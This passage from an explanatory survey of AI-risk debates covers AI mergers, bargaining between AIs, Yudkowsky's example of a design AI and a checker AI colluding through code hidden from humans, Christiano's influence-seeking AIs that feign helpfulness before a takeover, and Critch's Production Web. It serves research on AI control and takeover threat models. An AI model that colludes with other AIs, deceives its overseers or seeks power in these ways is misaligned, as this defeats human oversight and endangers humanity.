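where w is the weight that A's aims receive. This can give strange results. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each AI's utility is simply the share of resources spent on its product. If A's share is a and w is 0.6, the new AI maximises

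0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

This is highest when a is 1, so the new AI makes only paperclips, and B would never agree to the merger. One proposed solution is to choose the weight by lottery, so that B has some chance of getting everything. Diminishing returns also solve the problem. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, the same weight gives A about 69% of the resources and B about 31%.

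Critch has argued that agents with different beliefs would bet their future influence over the shared aims on their predictions, so control would gradually shift towards whichever agent predicted more accurately.

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), partly to reply to Hanson. If AIs can settle their differences by merging, they do not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so humans cannot count on that law to protect them too. Preserving today's legal institutions would then probably be futile.

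He also pointed out that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with one that refuses human control. The merged AI could not both accept and refuse that control. If merging brings a large advantage, AIs that remain under human control will lose ground to those that do not. Competition could therefore raise the risk well before any final merger.

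In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a June 2019 post, Dai described how power could concentrate even if AIs did not merge their aims. Companies stop growing partly because large groups of people are hard to manage. Employees shirk, departments fight over budgets, and managers spend money on monitoring. If copies of one AI did all the work and served the same owner, most of these costs would disappear, and the company could keep growing. Dai thought a country might even put its whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that did not. One power could therefore come to dominate even if every AI tried to do what its owner wanted.

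### Bargaining and enforcement

Two AIs that want to avoid a fight have to choose a deal and then make sure that neither can break it. The discussion under Dai's 2019 post included an example that separates these problems. Two powers, A and B, both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If the winner takes a prize worth $10 trillion, the expected values of war, in trillions, are

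A: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

B: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

Any enforced split that gives A more than $8 trillion and less than $10 trillion is therefore better for both than war. The range is $2 trillion wide because not fighting saves them that much in total. Where they settle within it depends on bargaining.

Without enforcement, the deal can fall apart even though both sides know the odds. Suppose they agree to roll a ten-sided die, with A winning on nine of the ten numbers. If A loses the roll, it can still go to war and will probably win, so B's chance of losing everything is

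0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B could instead surrender in return for a payment, but A could take the payment back once it controlled B's territory. Dai thought enforcement is usually the harder problem for people. Companies would gladly agree that nobody should shirk, for instance, but they cannot enforce the agreement.

The two AIs could solve the enforcement problem by jointly building a successor. They agree on its design, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. Neither then has to trust the other, because neither has the resources to break the deal. The successor keeps to the agreement because carrying it out is its goal.

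In the example, A and B divide the whole prize according to what each could win by fighting, so humans who can do no damage get a share only if one of the AIs values them. If humans could destroy $0.5 trillion of the prize before losing, the AIs would have reason to pay them up to that amount for peace. But the AIs could stop paying once they had disarmed the humans, unless the successor's aims included the payments and humans could verify this.

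### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky used this reasoning against plans to protect humans by setting AIs against each other. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that humans could not take part in deals between superintelligences, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expected that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

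Point 35 applies this to AIs that check each other's work. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI checking its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that let its design through. If the checker could verify this commitment, both would gain by deceiving the humans. Yudkowsky also gave a version that needs no such commitment, in which the designer's plans contain code, visible to the checker but not to the humans, for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs.

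This example shows a weakness in Drexler's safeguards. Limiting communication does not block a message inside the design, because the checker has to read the design to check it. Adding checkers still makes collusion harder, because each one has to recognise the offer and accept it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky paid too much attention to what the AIs would want. He argued that developers can keep training and selecting AIs until they find one that raises good objections to other AIs' proposals, whether or not it would gain by keeping quiet. This works only if developers can tell good objections from bad ones, which gets harder as proposals move beyond human understanding.

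Yudkowsky's point about the twenty superintelligences drew a different objection. In the later exchange with Drexler, one commenter argued that two AIs that both want to remake the universe are natural enemies, so each could equally well ally with humans against the other. Another replied that the AIs also have a common interest. The AI that wins the universe gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if humans switch both off, both get 0. Before they know which of them will win, both AIs therefore gain from removing the humans and then settling who gets the universe, even by tossing a coin. Humans might still be worth having as allies while they held real power, but the humans would have to persuade an AI that they wouldn't switch it off later.

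*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how a merger might look to the governments involved. In one of its endings, misaligned American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor and present it to their governments as a way to enforce peace. Each government accepts it out of fear of the other country. The successor's real aims are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it later kills humanity with biological weapons. The story is not evidence that AIs will do this, but it shows why rivalry between governments would not necessarily prevent their AIs from merging.

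### What could prevent a merger

The war example assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but either may have secret weapons or may be bluffing. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 40%. A won't accept less than $8 trillion, and B now expects

0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3

so B won't accept less than $3 trillion. Together they demand $11 trillion from a prize of $10 trillion, and no split satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%.

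AIs might be better than people at resolving such disagreements. If A has a secret advantage that would lose its value if revealed, B could commit in advance to give A a larger share once a jointly designed test confirmed the advantage. Critics reply that even admitting to a secret reveals information, and that the secret might be a way to cheat on the test. AIs may also be harder to hold to their promises than people are. A court can find a person, who has only one body, but a program that agrees to shut down may have hidden a copy elsewhere.

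Extortion could also complicate a merger. If a paperclip-making AI could destroy half of what its rival values, it could demand that their merged successor make more paperclips. AIs that expect to bargain would then have reason to acquire the means to threaten each other before negotiating, and doing so could start the war the merger was meant to avoid. An AI could refuse to reward threats made only to extract concessions, but there is no generally accepted way to distinguish such threats from ordinary bargaining power.

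A more basic doubt is whether AIs will have utility functions they can combine. Today's AIs are neural networks, and any goals they have may be spread through millions of internal connections. Dai answered that an AI might isolate the relevant part of its network, and that AIs able to do this would outcompete the rest. His broader argument, which doesn't depend on utility functions, was that AI designers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans do, and that developers will look for them because coordination is useful. This makes better coordination likely, but it doesn't show that AIs will reach the near-perfect coordination a full merger requires.

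Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who debated the question with Dai, based his main objection on the difference in degree. He agreed that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but he expected this ability to grow step by step. AIs would probably take over running the world when they were only modestly better at coordination than people. Barnett thought they would still need laws, compromise and trade at that stage, and that even powerful agents usually lose less by using these than by going to war. He also expected people to see power concentrating among AIs before it became extreme, and to be able to slow the process down. He thought the problem of flawless coordination could be left until later, when smarter minds could work on it.

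One commenter replied that a gradual process can still end with AIs acting as one agent. Dai asked how Barnett knew that the problem could still be solved after humans gave up control. If it couldn't, people would have to solve it first, perhaps by pausing AI and making humans more intelligent. Barnett answered that a problem that is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable is usually better left to more capable successors. He thought a catastrophic takeover unlikely within about fifty years. Dai asked whether he meant calendar years or years as fast-thinking AIs would experience them, since such AIs could do much more in the same amount of calendar time.

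Barnett's objection works better against a full merger than against Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences. The European empires never became one state or stopped fighting, yet they cooperated well enough to take other people's land. AIs that were only somewhat better than people at making deals with each other might likewise exclude humans while remaining rivals. Gradual change would help if people could see such deals forming and were willing to stop them. But the same coordination would make AIs more useful, so their owners would have reason to encourage it.

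### How merging changes the ranking

Merging can change which outcome looks riskier without making anyone more or less safe. Suppose that, in the invented example used earlier, the AIs merge in half of the multipolar futures before humanity's fate is settled, and these futures remain exactly as dangerous as before. They now count as unipolar:

| | Unipolar contribution | Multipolar contribution | Total risk |
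|---|---|---|---|
| Before reclassifying mergers | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| After reclassifying mergers | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Most of the risk now comes from the unipolar side instead of the multipolar side, although the total risk is the same. Someone who expects mergers and someone who ignores them could therefore agree on the total risk but rank the two outcomes differently.

A real merger would probably change the danger too. It would end wars between AIs and the competition that might stop an AI from sparing resources for people, but it would also remove any rival AI that humans could appeal to. When Barnett described the danger as one central agent dominating the world, Dai replied that he saw a roughly equal chance of the opposite problem, in which a decentralised future goes badly and few other remedies, if any, would work as well as a singleton.

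Much depends on whether any of the merging AIs cares about humans. Suppose each AI has an independent 10% chance of wanting humans to survive, and that humans die if no AI with power over them wants this. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of survival. If ten AIs merge as equals, the chance that at least one of them cares is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If ten AIs merge into one successor, humans may survive even if only one of the ten cares about them, provided that keeping them alive takes few resources. Suppose that this AI's utility rises from 0 to 1 if humans survive, that keeping them alive takes a millionth of all resources, and that each of the other AIs' utilities falls by a millionth as a result. If the successor weights the ten utilities equally, keeping humans alive adds 0.1 to its total and subtracts less than 0.000001, so it keeps them alive.

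If the AIs instead use a lottery to decide whose aims the successor will follow, a caring AI is no more likely to win than any other. Humans' chance of survival then falls from 65% back to 10%, unless the caring AI makes human survival a condition of entering the lottery. The chance also falls back towards 10% if similar training gives all ten AIs much the same aims.

Rivals could also exploit an AI's concern for humans by threatening to kill people unless it accepted less of everything else it wanted. Carrying out the threat might take them very little effort. Even if the bargain kept humans alive, they might live on a small reserve with no say over the future. Many definitions would count that as an existential catastrophe, though not as extinction.

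The timing of a merger matters as much as its terms. Humans might be able to demand a place in the agreement if AIs merge while humans still hold real power, but after a long period of economic competition, humans may already have lost their bargaining power or died.

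## 2019 to 2023: how economic competition could end in extinction without a takeover

Humans could lose their bargaining power, and eventually die out, without any AI deciding to attack them. If companies and countries have to automate to keep up with their rivals, people may hand the economy over to AI bit by bit, each time for a good reason, until they can't take it back. Between 2019 and 2021, Christiano and Critch wrote detailed scenarios of how this could happen, and in 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made an evolutionary argument for the same worry.

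In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson had worked out an early version for colonists who spread from star to star with nobody to enforce property rights in the places they reach. If their values vary and the process goes on long enough, the fastest travellers end up holding the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted. He later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In *The future of human evolution* (2004), Bostrom described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, popularised the idea in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which uses the name of an ancient god for competition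 that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. His "Ascended Economy" (2016) applied it to a closed network of companies that run without humans and gradually come to disregard human values.

### Christiano's gradual and sudden failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two failures, one gradual and one sudden, in a world where AI is already widely used. Christiano wanted them to replace the picture of a single malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He thought they were the most important problems if people failed to solve intent alignment, and he expected them to interact.

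The gradual failure begins with goals that are easy to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. Police forces, for instance, get better at reducing reported crime, which they can do by suppressing complaints as well as by preventing crime. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors in these companies try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers only make them feel that they have succeeded.

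People can correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. But as the economy becomes more complicated, they have to automate the corrections, and the systems that make them also pursue measurable goals of their own. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Humans end up unable to steer their society, which is an existential catastrophe under many definitions, but he did not say that they die.

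Tobias Baumann, who researches risks of future suffering, pointed out in the comments that human organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He accepted that this was true of the technology likely to be used, but not necessarily of advanced AI in general.

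The sudden failure comes from AIs that seek influence. Developers train an AI by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Christiano pointed out that an AI seeking influence would score well too, because doing what its developers reward is a good way to get influence. He did not know how often training would produce such AIs. Many different goals give an AI a reason to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But training changes an AI gradually, so the AI might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

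Such AIs would be hard to remove. If people gave more power to AIs that seemed helpful, AIs seeking power would do best by seeming helpful, so at first they would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Their incentives would change once society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, leaving humans with many powerful AIs that they could not get rid of. Humans could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order one day and found that the machines ignored it. The sudden failure therefore does end in a takeover, one that resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn but is carried out by many separate AIs.

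Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this step in the comments. He argued that the AIs with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but that does not make it likely. Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo thought AIs would find it difficult to coordinate a catastrophe if each had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. If he is right, the danger of a multipolar outcome depends partly on how powerful each AI is, and humans are safer among many weak AIs than among a few strong ones.

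Readers also disagreed about whether anyone dies. The news site Vox described the gradual failure as humans becoming irrelevant, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, complained that Christiano's wording had obscured the role of robot armies. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the sudden failure. He thought that in the gradual failure, developers could probably build AIs that avoided killing people, since killing is easy to recognise and penalise. But he expected AI to advance so quickly by then that a robot takeover would follow anyway, perhaps within about a year. On this account, the gradual failure is mainly the period when people lose their last chance to prevent something worse.

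Sam Clarke, who wrote a short summary of the post, concluded that the gradual failure would leave humans either extinct or mostly disempowered and that the sudden one would most likely end in extinction. He reasoned that AIs trained on poor measures of what humans want would still have goals somewhat closer to human wishes than AIs with arbitrary goals would, so they might leave people alone. One reader replied that humans can look after themselves unless AIs exterminate them or massively disrupt the planet, as happens in Critch's stories.

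### From management software to the loss of oxygen

In 2020, Critch and the AI researcher David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, a research agenda on preventing human extinction. One of its main ideas is "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which humans could not stop once it was deployed. People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, and most large changes to the planet would take it outside that range unless someone prevented it. A prepotent AI could therefore kill everyone without being hostile.

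Critch discussed the agenda in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said he uses "existential risk" to mean extinction, unlike Bostrom. He thought the most likely source of that risk was externalities, meaning harm that people do to others without having to compensate them. A company has a commercial reason to build AI that does what its customers want, but much less reason to prevent harm that many companies cause together. He also thought the usual concept of safety was too narrow, because it suggests a sudden accident in one place, whereas the destruction of humanity could take years and involve many industries.

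*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrated this with a story called the Production Web. Several technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their job, including some of the work of settling disputes between employees. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind, so automation spreads through almost every industry and extends to the jobs of some chief executives.

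The most automated companies negotiate faster and complete more deals, so they form a small economy among themselves. It includes suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies become self-sufficient. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

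The companies switch to digital currencies because human banks are now too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they relied on. People have little basis for a legal case, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its actual aims are encoded in a huge set of numbers that developers once tuned for good business results.

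Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies have defended their facilities well, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until humans go extinct.

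Christiano described a similar trap in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". AIs would then be doing almost everything in the world. They would not want people to reverse the change, and together they could easily prevent it.

In the Production Web, competition leads to extinction only if the AIs' aims also give too little weight to human survival, and owners and governments fail to correct the AIs while they still can. Competition discourages them from slowing down to check, but it doesn't explain why people would keep paying for machines that were about to take their air. This is one reason Christiano and Shulman doubted in 2021 that competition alone would kill everyone.

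Whether the story lacks a takeover is also debatable. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* defines a takeover as any scenario in which AIs with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. By that definition, the Production Web and both of Christiano's failures are takeovers. The Production Web avoids one only in the narrower sense that no AI or group of AIs sets out to seize power from humans. Force still matters, since the companies could not finish the process if people could shut them down.

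### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Critch told the story in several versions to show how little the ending depended on the details.

| Version | What happens along the way |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers and later engineers. The companies abandon human banks. |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers and later managers. |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. |
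| Flash economy | Automated trading organisations spread through the world economy within months. |

In each version, companies automate until humans have no control, and humans then die for lack of resources. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives if different people lead at different times.

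Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop, some form of feedback that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, that feedback is competition, which rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, eventually including humans. If a regulator closes one automated company, or a developer builds a more careful but slower AI, customers can go to a competitor. Critch therefore argued that aligning or shutting down particular AIs might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing how they all interact.

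Critch still thought work on individual AIs was useful. One way to prevent the Production Web is to give all the AIs strong preferences against human extinction. Another is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and set up more cooperative ways of doing business. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary, though he admitted that nobody had worked out what level would be tolerable. Some RAAPs are also useful. For example, Critch supported a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for private regulators to compete to find good ways to control AI risks, so that competition would help regulation keep up with the technology.

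Critch chose the same ending for every version, so the versions do not show that a real economy would behave this way. Better evidence would come from cases where people tried hard to stop such a process and failed. The version with adapting banks does include an attempt, which fails because governments compete for business. Governments do not always yield to this pressure, and Critch cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. Whether the process is robust therefore depends on the industry and on how well governments cooperate.

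### Fast versions and the comparison with a singleton

The best-known fast process in Critch's post is the "flash war". Two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, each country programs its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. In another, human officers read the system's warnings but have public instructions to retaliate just as heavily. In both, one country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

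Unlike the Production Web, a flash war needs no automated economy and no AI with aims of its own, and it could be over before anyone had time to negotiate. It begins with a malfunction, so more reliable detectors would make it less likely, whereas the Production Web can go wrong while every product works as advertised. Critch still called it a RAAP, because the underlying process is the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, whether a person or a machine gives the final order. Critch's examples include nuclear arsenals and fleets of autonomous weapons. The claim that everyone dies is a strong one, since it is disputed whether even an all-out nuclear war would leave no survivors.

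In the flash economy, a company releases software that finds and negotiates business deals on its own. Developers use it to set up automated organisations that take a cut of the profits. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They also run anonymous news sites, which first leak information that helps them win business and later improve their public image. By the end of the first year, one organisation is building 100,000 free houses a day. Most people are delighted, which makes it hard for worried officials to organise opposition. Early in the second year, an organisation brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones are sent to pressure some of the leaders to agree. This coercion makes the flash economy closer to an ordinary takeover than the slow versions are.

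Three organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. Even if every factory shut down after one day, one factory would lead to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, on the tenth day. The story shows how little time people might have between noticing the factories and losing the resources they live on, although limits on energy, materials and land would soon slow this growth.

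Critch used these factories to compare multipolar and unipolar outcomes. He thought they might be more likely to appear under multipolar conditions, because competition selects for companies and AIs that produce things faster, though he was sure that a singleton could build them too. His view that more of the danger is multipolar rests partly on this assumption, which he supported only with the general point about selection. The assumption is plausible if an AI without rivals would be free to grow slowly. But if Bostrom is right that AIs with very different aims would all seek resources, a misaligned AI might build the factories even without competitors. Competition makes the most difference to the behavior of AIs that would otherwise have left room for humans, so the assumption is stronger if such AIs are common.

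### Hendrycks on natural selection

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made selection the centre of his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out:

- variation, meaning that the members of a population differ;
- retention, meaning that later members resemble earlier ones;
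- differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread more than others because of how they differ.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks expected AIs to meet all of them because developers build many different AIs, base new ones on earlier ones and keep the ones that do best. He thought competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AIs that replace people, deceive them and gain power. He called such AIs selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others.

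Hendrycks also doubted that what makes humans and other animals cooperate would protect people from AIs. Animals often help their relatives, for instance, but AIs would be more like one another than like humans. People also cooperate by returning favours, and humans might eventually have none to offer AIs. He concluded that humanity could lose control of its future, which might or might not mean extinction.

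A calculation with invented numbers shows how selection could work on a small difference. Suppose that AIs that spend something on protecting humans increase their resources by 9% in each round of competition, while AIs that spend nothing on this grow by 10%. If the careless AIs start with 1% of all resources, the ratio of their resources to those of the protective AIs after n rounds is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.09)ⁿ

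The two groups are equal after about 500 rounds, and the careless AIs hold 99% after about 1,000. If a round takes a year, people have centuries to respond, but if it takes a day, they have less than three years. The number of rounds matters as much as the size of the advantage. *Space races* makes a related point about Hanson's model, in which colonists settle in many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Colonists who travel very long distances at a time would go through few generations, and competition might change their behaviour less.

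An AI that cares about humans could avoid the disadvantage by growing as fast as its rivals now and spending resources on humans later, once growth had slowed. Both kinds of AI would then grow by 10%, and the ones that don't care about humans would gain no advantage. Selection would favour patience, which is compatible with caring about people. This is a good reply to the idea that competition must eliminate every human value in the long run, but a weaker reply to the fear of extinction, because humans need air, water and food throughout, and an AI can't wait a century to provide them. Patience would save people only if keeping them alive took almost no resources, or if all the competitors had to spend resources on it.

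### Who is accountable

The Production Web has no obvious culprit. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this the basis of a classification in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023). They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. This gave them six types of risk:

| Type | How the harm comes about |
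|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people build or use the AI, and nobody in particular is accountable for the result. |
| Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect the AI to affect society much. |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect but thought it would be good. |
| Wilful indifference | The creators knew of the harm and allowed it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. |
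| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals use AI to do harm. |
| State weaponisation | States use AI in war or to control people. |

Societal-scale harm includes much more than extinction. Critch and Russell's example of automated harm with diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars of US stock market value. They put the Production Web in the same category.

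The categories do not correspond to the number of AIs that end up in power. A dominant AI that escaped from a laboratory whose staff thought it harmless would fall into the "bigger than expected" category, but so would several AIs that escaped in the same way. Many developers could also share responsibility for research that led to one dominant AI. The classification is more useful for deciding what to do, because a law that makes creators liable can deter indifference but is harder to apply when thousands of companies each contribute a little.

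Even with only one company and one AI, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Critch quotes an example from Katja Grace in which Bob, a businessman, uses an AI whose aims differ from his. They find an arrangement that suits them both but leaves everyone else worse off. In her words, "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". The harm required both Bob's misuse of the AI and the AI's misalignment.

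## 2021: Critch, Christiano and Shulman on whether competition alone could kill everyone

On 31 March 2021, Critch published the Production Web, his story of automated companies that use up the resources humans need to survive. Many of the comments were about why a company's owners would die along with everyone else if its AI served them. Christiano and Shulman thought that AIs that really served their owners would not let this happen, so the AIs in the story had to be misaligned. Critch thought each AI could serve its owners well enough to stay in use while competition still killed everyone.

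Solving intent alignment would remove most of the extinction risk from a multipolar outcome if Christiano and Shulman are right, but much of that risk would remain if Critch is right.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised the puzzle early on. She thought the AIs in Critch's stories failed in the usual way, by not pursuing what their own users wanted. She agreed that having many AIs could create extra technical problems. AIs serving different users might fall into a tragedy of the commons, in which each does what is best for its own user and all the users end up worse off. Aligned AIs might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so they would need to be safe without being any weaker. Kosoy suspected that fully meeting this requirement was impossible and that aligned AIs would need a significant head start. But she didn't see either problem in the stories. Critch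 replied that the tragedy of the commons was exactly what he had in mind.

### Whether an aligned company would let its shareholders die

Christiano accepted that competition would make companies automate, trade and produce as much as they could, but he thought an aligned company would do the same. He couldn't find the point in the story where such a company used its resources against its shareholders. People already compete to produce and save, and most of what they make eventually becomes something that somebody wants. He asked why this should change if aligned AIs did the work.

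Christiano also asked about particular decisions. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as other machines work to supply factories with electricity. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming should explain the situation to its board and ask for help. He could think of two reasons why neither happened. Perhaps the original AIs had handed control to others that weren't aligned, in which case he agreed with Kosoy. Or perhaps they were still aligned but had to invest nearly everything to keep up. In that case, he didn't see why an AI couldn't keep accumulating resources and still use them as the shareholders asked.

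Critch answered with a story about a company board and its automated chief executive. At first the board corrects the AI in regular meetings. These slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to make more decisions without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange a deal, and Critch pointed to competition law as one obstacle. Although the AI has followed its instructions throughout, the company has drifted away from what its owners care about.

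Christiano considered this a clear case of misalignment. If researchers made no progress on alignment at all, he would expect an AI to keep its board happy while moving further and further from what the board really wants. He said the same of an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, and that knows its actions will lead to its owners' deaths.

Part of the disagreement was over the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but

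0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which is practically zero. This is a fair warning about small errors, but it models extinction only if each error has an independent chance of doing damage that nobody can repair. Companies make mistakes every day and correct most of them, and a mostly aligned AI would help. Critch's argument needs the errors to build up in one direction. He thought they would, because companies would find it easy to make deals about simple aims like production and hard to make deals about complicated ones like protecting human values.

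Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he still put the AIs in the story very low on any such scale, because they knew they could do something much better for their owners and didn't care.

Another commenter questioned whether even today's companies have the aim Christiano assumed. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, which doesn't always benefit their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor that the shareholder also owns shares in. So an AI that did exactly what a company rewards could harm the company's owners. This supports Critch's view that competition and poor alignment are hard to separate, but it doesn't explain why the owners would tolerate the harm once it threatened their lives.

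### How much it costs to look after humans

Critch thought that companies that planned to use their resources only to acquire more would tend to beat those that also pursued other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly. In his example, the average saving rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the world has fallen by about half.

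The calculation depends on how saving affects growth. Suppose a small group's wealth grows at r times the rate of the whole economy. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, the group's wealth has grown by a factor of G^r, so its share of the world has changed by a factor of

G^r / G = G^(r − 1)

If growth is proportional to the saving rate, r is 95/99, or about 0.96. With G at 10,000, the group keeps about 0.69 of its original share, so it loses about a third rather than Christiano's half. The result is closer to his figure if the economy doubles each round and the group reinvests 95% of everything it owns, not just of its income, while others reinvest 99%. The group then keeps about 0.58 of its share. Either way, the loss is small for so much growth.

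The result looks very different if caring for humans slows growth by more:

| What the careful group does | Growth rate relative to the economy | Fraction of its original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% when the average is 99% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Loses a tenth of its growth rate to human oversight | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Loses a quarter of its growth rate | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Loses half of its growth rate | 0.50 | 0.01 |
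| Saves 25% when the average is 99% | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The bottom row uses Christiano's figure for the world's saving rate at the time. His optimism therefore depends on people saving far more than they do now. He thought they could, because a group with advanced AI could use a small fraction of its initial wealth to pay for rapidly rising living standards for everybody.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he disagreed about the early years, when human oversight might be expensive. If a board needs a day to approve what its AI could decide in a minute, oversight mainly slows down everything the company does, rather than using up part of its income. If oversight halves the growth rate, the careful group ends up with a hundredth of its original share. If it only takes part of the group's income, as Christiano assumed, the group keeps most of its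 share. Much of the disagreement is about how large the penalty from oversight would be, and neither of them had a measurement of it.

Christiano could accept the larger penalty and still blame misalignment. A board has to approve each decision only if it can't trust the AI to decide as the board would. With a well-aligned AI, the meetings would be unnecessary and would no longer slow the company down. He asked Critch what other advantage the ruthless companies would have. Critch answered that coordination would itself be a heavy burden on anyone trying to preserve human values.

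A shrinking share also doesn't kill anyone by itself. If a group's share of the economy falls to a hundredth of what it was while the economy grows 10,000-fold, the group is still 100 times richer. Its members would die only if someone took or destroyed what they need, or if the price of air, water and food rose faster than their wealth. Christiano didn't find it plausible that keeping the planet habitable would become very expensive compared with world output. He thought competition would do harm mainly through war or insecure property rights, so people should think about treaties that could prevent these. Critch said such harm was central to his picture too.

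Christiano added that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. Countries with lower taxes might gradually outcompete others, but he expected this to happen even more slowly, and he thought seizures in war would matter much more.

A later reviewer called Critch's post one of the most important on the subject but doubted that the economy would be so efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against automation. Both would slow the process and give people more time to respond.

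### Shulman on the great powers

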